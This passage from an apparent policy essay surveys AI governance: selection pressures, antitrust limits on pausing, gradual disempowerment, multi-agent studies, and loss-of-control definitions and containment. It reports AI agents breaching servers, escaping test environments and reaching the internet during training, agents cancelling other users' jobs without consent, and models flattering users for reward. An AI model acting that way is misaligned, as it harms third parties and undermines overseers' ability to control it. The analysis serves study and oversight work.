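All of this assumes that weaker constraints help a system spread. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts it in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He complains that Hendrycks offers a string of verbal arguments instead of a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models.

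Cowen wants any model to include two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Few of us try to hire ruthless employees, so there is little reason to expect us to pick ruthless software. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results so that serving the employer also serves the agent. A system that shirks somewhat may still do plenty of useful work, and people can stop investing in one that shirks completely, which is also a form of selection.

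If Cowen's first point is right, the advantage in the example above could become negative. If buyers' dislike of unruly agents made the weak variant grow 5 percent slower than its rival, its tiny share would halve in about 14 rounds without any government action.

Hendrycks's paper partly answers Cowen, although it wasn't written as a reply. People select AI systems that appear to please them. During training, they reward a model for statements they believe to be true, so once the model can answer more accurately than they can, agreeing with their mistakes can earn more reward than correcting them. Buyers who choose freely could still end up with systems that are good at seeming useful. This also weakens the argument about contracts, since a contract can reward only what the employer can observe.

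The person harmed by an AI agent is often not its buyer. A company that buys a coding agent has a strong reason to reject one that deletes its files, but less reason to pay extra for one that never trespasses on a stranger's server. The Australian health agency whose portal OpenAI's agent entered could not select against that agent because it had no say in choosing it.

Cowen is right that the paper doesn't establish which way selection will push over time, which greatly affects how worried one should be. In the Marginal Revolution post, he also asks how Hendrycks can justify publicly giving a probability of doom above 80 percent without a model. The growth example doesn't help because it takes the advantage as an input, and nobody has measured one. The objection still leaves a narrower case for intervention. Markets will correct AI systems' faults fairly well when buyers notice and suffer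 from them. Governance is most valuable for faults that buyers don't notice or that harm somebody else.

### Competition policy pulls two ways

If rivalry drives the selection, reducing rivalry looks like an obvious remedy. Hendrycks illustrates the extreme case with an imaginary lab, OpenMind, that learns to build human-level AI that always serves human wellbeing. It sells the system so cheaply that nobody else bothers to build one, so nearly all advanced AI reflects its designers' good intentions. This leaves little variation for selection to act on.

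The story also depends on OpenMind's researchers being trustworthy and resisting the corruption of power, and Hendrycks calls the scenario highly improbable. A monopoly replaces the risk that bad systems spread with the risk that the one dominant system, or the people who run it, will be bad. Customers then have no alternative, and a government may come to depend on the company it is supposed to regulate.

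Some people in the industry already feel this discomfort. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI companies, which he said had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

Breaking up the leading firms, or helping new ones enter, has the opposite effects. Each company has less power over its customers and politics, but more companies are under pressure to release first, the market has more variants to select among, and any agreement to slow down has to include more parties. The European Union's antitrust chief appears to put more weight on the benefits, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

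The selection framing supports only the half of competition policy that limits rivalry. Someone who fears both the race and a handful of powerful companies, as seems reasonable, needs measures that reduce rivalry on one matter only. For instance, companies could agree on how long to test a model before using it and still compete on price and quality. A legal minimum standard has a similar effect without requiring an agreement, though it may keep small firms out if it is expensive to meet.

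### Amodei's proposals for pacing

The most prominent current attempt at such a measure comes from Amodei (2026), who heads one of the companies in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks from AI more acute.

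Two things had changed Amodei's mind about the need to slow down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face incident in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

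He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
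- Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes measures of increasing difficulty within the third step. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

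In the growth example, pacing mostly changes how long each round lasts. Ninety-five rounds take almost 24 years if each lasts three months, but less than two years if AI systems redesign themselves every week. Slowing the rounds delays the outcome but doesn't change which variant wins, so pacing helps only if the extra time is used for something else. Amodei thinks alignment research could use that time. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, in his view, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His remedy comes from the selection framing, and much of its benefit depends on alignment research succeeding.

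The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build more powerful AI first.

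Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR then found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

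The Straits Times points out that this last commitment is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic is now offering to slow down to about 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least in the range of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Even these totals probably overstate the delay, since researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

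The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly what the selection framing predicts. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", and Lotz quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone can delay only as long as its lead allows, so if the companies are that close, one that waited 90 days with every model while its rivals did not could soon lose its lead. Anthropic may have had other reasons for choosing 14 days, and it says it may lengthen the period.

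Amodei, however, argues that one company can change the others through what he calls a race to the top. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. This is selection for safety through the labour market, and it fits Cowen's point that people choose what to keep. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The approach also works best for practices that outsiders can see, and Amodei no longer treats it as sufficient, since he is asking for a law.

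Embedded evaluators have a similar limit while they remain voluntary. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator who can report a breach but not punish it does little to reduce the advantage of cutting corners, apart from the damage to the company's reputation. However, the evaluator does provide a trustworthy record of who complied, which any later penalty or agreement would need.

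### What antitrust law allows

If a company acting alone can't wait long, the companies could agree to wait together, but that may be illegal in the United States. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) works through the problem.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

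The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that decides on its own to pause is safe because it has agreed to nothing. A formal pact among developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor who tests models and triggers pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors that would keep a pause in place would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

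Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the potential harms are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

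On 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint almost entirely from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company did not intend to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

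An exemption from Congress would settle the matter, but it has little support. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too. One of them noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, or quick answers for companies that ask in advance whether a specific plan is lawful. Guidance could fairly easily reduce the legal risk of joint safety research, because such research need not restrict what anyone sells. It would have to go further to protect a pause, which is meant to restrict output for a while.

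Felstead argues that a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not conspiring with competitors. The companies would not need to negotiate with each other, so they would get less practice at colluding on other things. The law would also bind the developer that would never have signed an agreement, which is the one that matters in the growth example. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent, and an American law would still leave developers in other countries free to continue.

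## Whether competition would disempower people even with aligned AI

A law that stopped every frontier developer at the same threshold would provide more time, and the usual plan is to use it for alignment research. If aligning every AI system would end the danger, then liability, pacing and antitrust waivers matter mainly because they help people finish the alignment work and adopt it, and governments could drop most of them afterwards. But if competition could disempower people even with aligned AI, governance matters in its own right, and a funder who paid only for alignment would leave much of the risk in place.

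*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could disempower people even if AI systems are aligned. Hendrycks expected competition to spread selfish systems, but this argument also applies to obedient ones. It doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities or on any AI system seeking power.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But it is also because these institutions depend on people. A café sells coffee to people with money, most of whom have it because somebody pays them to work. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. States need taxpayers,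 clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so the worst have tended to die out with the communities that held them.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest case they offer is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and it has less reason to respond to citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. The example only partly supports the premise, since even a rentier state needs people to run it.

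The next premise is that AI removes the need. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may be able to do those other tasks too. Companies would then face the pressure Hendrycks described to drop human supervision, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence would worry about a rival that doesn't. Alignment doesn't relieve this pressure and may add to it, because an employer will more readily replace staff with a system it can trust.

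Customers' preference for work made by people looks like a weak defence against AI competition in ordinary products. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes a market experiment in which games made entirely by AI did better than games by amateurs and professionals, even when the researchers made the lack of human involvement obvious. The human producers had enjoyed the work and expected to win. Customers may feel differently about nurses or judges than about games.

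If institutions no longer need people, the deliberate controls weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little by ignoring voters, and with automated police and surveillance it could stop a protest before it starts. AI systems could keep a destructive ideology going after it had ruined its human followers. Where markets already reward products that harm people, such as addictive entertainment, AI would supply them more effectively.

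Kulveit and colleagues then argue that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and sway public opinion. Even a sensible fix for one problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would rely on the state for money while the state, funded by AI profits, would no longer depend on them.

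In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide very little. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think either would be an enormous loss if permanent, and that the severe one could end in extinction.

### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups:

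- Measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard new laws are for a person to understand.
- Limiting AI influence, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and encouraging norms against overly autonomous AI.
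- Strengthening human influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can still read, and AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent.
- Aligning whole systems, which means basic research on how a society of people and AI systems could go on serving people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" warns that limits on AI influence will probably "serve mostly as stopgaps". Every limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by evading it. A country that keeps people in charge could also fall behind one that doesn't, so the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say.

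This relies mostly on the two least developed groups of remedies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Their proposals also still need alignment research, because an AI delegate that subtly misrepresented its client would speed up the loss of influence.

Disempowerment is also hard to measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work or gained a very productive assistant. The post suggests supplementing figures on AI adoption with interviews and other social science.

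### Davidson's objection that owners and leaders keep power

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, wrote a detailed criticism of the paper, though he called his criticism very rough. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't see why they would all lose control.

People who own shares, land and data centres would receive the income that now goes to workers, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own property, because a person can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would push those wages towards the cost of running the systems, because developers could add more of them cheaply. Governments could tax any wages above that cost.

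He makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most films, news and ideas, but the people with money would still choose among them. As for the state, a few dozen people lead the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would foresee their own loss of power, and they are few enough to make a deal.

Davidson concludes that, without misalignment, the likely result is a dangerous concentration of power in a small group. He can construct a story in which even that group loses out. In it, companies sell AI that flatters its users because truthful AI makes the companies look bad, governments prefer AI that justifies their arms races, and nobody with influence hears the warning in time. He found this more convincing than he had expected. Still, he guesses, without deriving the number from a model, that scenarios in which everyone loses power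 even though alignment is solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better by people's own standards, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Similarly, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deference as a problem only when it does harm, for instance by distorting people's picture of reality or their judgement of what they value.

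### What the replies rescue

Some, but not all, of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that he means a system that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that the danger would depend on misalignment if it meant carrying out what all of humanity would want after careful thought. But Davidson says that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

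The replies about ownership are only partly convincing. Property is worth something only while a state enforces it, and people who live on capital, such as pensioners, may starve if they lose it because they can't earn more as a worker could. Kulveit also gave the example of the British tax authority, which collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how much it takes or where it goes. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. These cases show that formal owners can lose control of what they own. However, the kings and landowners lost power to other people, which fits Davidson's conclusion better than it fits everyone losing power. The kings also resisted, and Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I before executing him.

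Kulveit has a better reply, which is that he thinks presidents and chief executives often serve the organisations they nominally run. He expects a ministry's AI to be loyal to the ministry and not to the minister, so every AI system could be aligned with its institution while no person was really in charge. Davidson asks why the minister wouldn't notice and change the system's instructions. A minister who could act alone presumably would, but one who had to answer to colleagues, courts and a budget office might not be able to, since most countries deliberately prevent a single person from redirecting the state.

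Another coauthor offered a simple model of the competitive pressure. Two groups, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for power. The first asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while the second adds the condition that its people stay in charge. The coauthor expects the first group to survive, with its people no longer in control.

Whether that follows depends on whether keeping people in charge reduces a group's resources once or puts it at a lasting disadvantage in growth. Suppose the two groups start with equal resources. If keeping people in charge uses up a tenth of the second group's resources once, its share of the total falls to 47 percent and stays there. If it instead lets the rival grow 1 percent faster in every round, the second group's share falls to 10 percent after 221 rounds and keeps falling.

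Competition threatens people's part in making decisions much more than their ownership of the results. Another critic of the paper estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of GDP, a share that would shrink as the economy grew, though keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost far more at first. Letting people keep the profits and eventually decide how to spend them need not slow an aligned AI down much. But having people approve each decision could be a handicap in every round of competition, because AI systems may be able to simulate a whole meeting in seconds.

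That makes it important to know whether a system is aligned before handing decisions to it. The same author replied that strong assurance of alignment would be expensive even for an aligned system, and that people who went ahead without it would win. A cheap and reliable test of alignment would remove much of this advantage, so the gradual disempowerment argument is a separate reason to fund interpretability.

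The premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them still holds, and Davidson accepts it for ordinary citizens. Competition will also plausibly push people out of decisions that AI can make better than they can. The claim that economy, culture and state will each make the others serve people less well is weaker. Davidson wondered why they wouldn't keep one another serving people, given that they start out doing so fairly well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in the scenario only makes things worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence organise, strike and change governments, and Jedlička expects serious conflict where Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could weaken people's ability to resist, which is reasonable for the late stages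 but applies less to the early ones.

The step from most people losing power to everyone losing it is the weakest in the argument. Nobody has explained convincingly why the last few owners and leaders would let it happen if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they asked.

If Davidson is correct, governance still matters in its own right, because a future in which a few hundred people decide everything would be terrible for everyone else, but the most useful measures change. Requiring a human to approve important decisions does little for the public if that human belongs to the small group in charge. Wide ownership would help more. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on a new payment each year. Limits on what a president or chief executive can order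 AI systems to do would also help. Davidson offers the reassurance that a few dozen leaders can strike a deal more easily than thousands of people can, but this is less comforting for everyone else, because their problem is that so few people hold power.

Davidson would also leave much of the work until later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and to use AI in responding. Waiting is reasonable for leaders, who would keep the means to respond, but riskier for ordinary citizens, who have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them.

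### Two experiments with groups of agents

No society has stopped needing its people, so nobody can test the whole argument. But researchers can test a smaller claim it relies on, which is that AI systems can each do their job acceptably and still produce a bad result together.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, did this with five models and 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several people want something from a shared resource that can't fully satisfy them all. Sometimes a single agent serves everyone, and sometimes each person has an agent of their own. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other:

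| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of fixes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

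In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a special request, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

So giving each user an agent did not ensure good service for the group. But most of these failures look like clumsiness rather than ruthless competition. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. In the food orders and bookings, agents often committed before another agent's message had reached them. The GPT and Qwen agents did cancel or shrink other users' computing jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group, though a user whose job was cancelled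 would be unlikely to consider that a success.

Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies, which differed by setting. At the clinic, instructions such as not to offer urgent patients an alternative in place of a same-day visit raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent helped groups of every size. These results are encouraging for governance, since shared rules and a recognised authority repaired much of the damage. Concentration of power remains a concern, because the single agent did well partly by seeing everyone's requests and settling the conflicts, and outside a laboratory somebody would have to own that agent.

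*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) removed the conflict between users by giving each team a common task. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and savings because no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95 percent, and treating only those 27 would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

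The researchers compared one agent working alone with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 35 or 36 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between agent and team, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from one agent's, or even from the same team's behavior on a different task.

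Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and, when they noticed it, were less likely to try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently account for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Group chats and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

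This is the best evidence so far for Kulveit's point about institutions, because it shows that models that behave acceptably alone can form an organisation that doesn't. An earlier study from Anthropic found that groups of agents reached less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did. If the same holds in real businesses, competition would favour the groups, which is the link the argument needs between poor coordination and disempowerment. But a team of nine agents is much easier to change than a ministry or an economy, because one person can redesign it in an afternoon.

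Researchers can use simulations like these to show that a failure is possible and to find which change prevents it. They can't use them to estimate how common the failure will be, because they choose scenarios that force a conflict. Both studies also leave out voters, courts and customers who can switch suppliers, and neither lets successful groups grow while the rest shrink. A closer test would run for many rounds, give more computing power to the groups that earned the most, and let the human owners watch and change the rules. If the owners' wishes had less influence each round even though every agent followed its instructions, that result would be much harder for Davidson to explain.

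## The loss-of-control framing and the case for oversight and containment

The loss-of-control framing defines AI risk by its outcome, in which people can no longer decide what happens to them. Carlsmith describes AI systems that seize power, and Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that gradually stop needing people, but both accounts end with this outcome. The framing's main attraction is that someone who can't tell which account is more likely can still try to prevent the outcome.

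### What official documents mean by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, is the closest thing to an agreed international reference. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The 2025 edition specified "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The new wording more clearly covers cases in which people know how to regain control but would have to sacrifice a great deal to do it.

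The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", however long the loss lasts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and a Californian law, uses almost the same words.

The Medicare breach arguably counts as a loss of control under the European definition, because OpenAI's agent did things the company neither authorised nor stopped. It falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, since nothing suggests that OpenAI would have found it costly to regain control once it knew what the agent was doing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several definitions and finds no common one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". On its widest reading,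 even a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails would qualify.

A claim about whether loss of control has happened, or could happen soon, means little without a definition. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss-of-control scenarios, as Computer Weekly reported. OpenAI's incidents later that year don't refute this judgement, because the company regained control. But they involved one of the abilities that the report said could lead to such scenarios. According to Inside Privacy, those abilities include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

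All these definitions most naturally fit a system that escapes direction at an identifiable moment. People can also hand over control gradually, until they depend on a system too heavily to take it back. *Signals in the Noise* treats both as loss of control and describes the gradual kind as accumulating through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern their lives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if trading programs reacted to one another too fast for anyone to follow, neither people nor any of the programs would be directing the market.

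### Remedies that work whatever the cause

The European code also lists possible sources from which loss of control "may emerge", including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. A reader can doubt any item on that list and still accept the definition. The case for oversight and containment doesn't depend on a particular cause either. An agent might enter a server without permission because it has a lasting goal, because training left it with a bad habit, because its instructions were ambiguous or because a malicious user told it to. Clearer instructions would not remove the lasting goal, and better training might not stop a determined user, but closing the network connection can block the agent in all four cases.

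Monitoring a system and being able to halt it can be useful even when no one knows why it is misbehaving. Incident reporting lets other developers and governments take precautions before anyone has worked out why a system failed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Developers can base one on what a system is unable to do, without claiming to know what it wants.

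Official bodies and lawmakers have mostly favored remedies of this kind. The Safety Report recommends layering several measures. According to IISD, a policy institute, the report highlights tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting and "threat modeling", which means working out in advance how harm could occur. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, members of the US Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

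The framing is less neutral about causes in practice than in principle. Every cause in the European code's list is a property of a model or something a model does. The list omits haste, competition between developers and public dependence on AI, so a company that works through it will study its models but may never examine its deadlines.

OpenAI's framework has the same focus. It sorts models into three tiers by how independently they can work, how well they can deceive and what unauthorised actions they could take. A model in the lowest tier can finish complex tasks but falls short of experts. One in the middle tier matches an expert and can reliably escape detection in a variety of tests. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory.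 If a model did reach the highest tier, developers could no longer rely on monitoring, one of the framing's main remedies, and would need the others to make up for it.

### What OpenAI changed during 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest example of these remedies at one company. OpenAI had found in July that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. It now relies on four layers of protection: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with the ability to intervene. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or raise the alarm.

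The balance between the layers changes as more people use a model. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The classifiers in it are automatic filters that look for dangerous use.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Safeguards OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
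| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its own models to continually test the barriers. If a model reaches the internet, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also stop a job themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if this system breaks down.

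The September incident shows which delays this removes. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

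Detection took 15 minutes, compared with 54 days for the Medicare breach. Most of the delay came between noticing the problem and acting on it. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said that staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule applied to the September alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to stop the job, so a faster switch would not have helped much. The automatic pause is the more important change because it doesn't require a decision.

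Oversight also requires a lot of computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much as the monitored models used to generate their output. A rival that skipped monitoring could use that computing power for research or charge lower prices, which is the kind of advantage that careless developers have in the selection framing.

Outsiders have few ways to check how well any of this works. OpenAI's employees can nominate an incident for public disclosure, but an internal advisory group settles disagreements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). California has sued OpenAI over at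 least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which OpenAI could not then relax whenever it liked.

Safety cases could give outsiders something specific to examine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Next year's aircraft will obey the same physics as this year's, but an argument that a model cannot escape its environment may fail as soon as the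 next model is better at finding gaps.

### The argument that oversight cannot last

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, think this problem gets worse over time. They treat oversight as one of several ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. In the oversight scenario, the systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable any that plan to destroy humanity.

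Cappelen and his coauthors begin their objection by arguing that every safety measure depends on something that can fail, which they call a bottleneck. A person who must approve an AI system's use of a weapon may fail to notice a trick, a shutdown switch may not work, and a programmer may make a mistake in the monitoring software. Each failure may be unlikely, but the question is whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, with many AI systems in many places, and small risks add up over that time.

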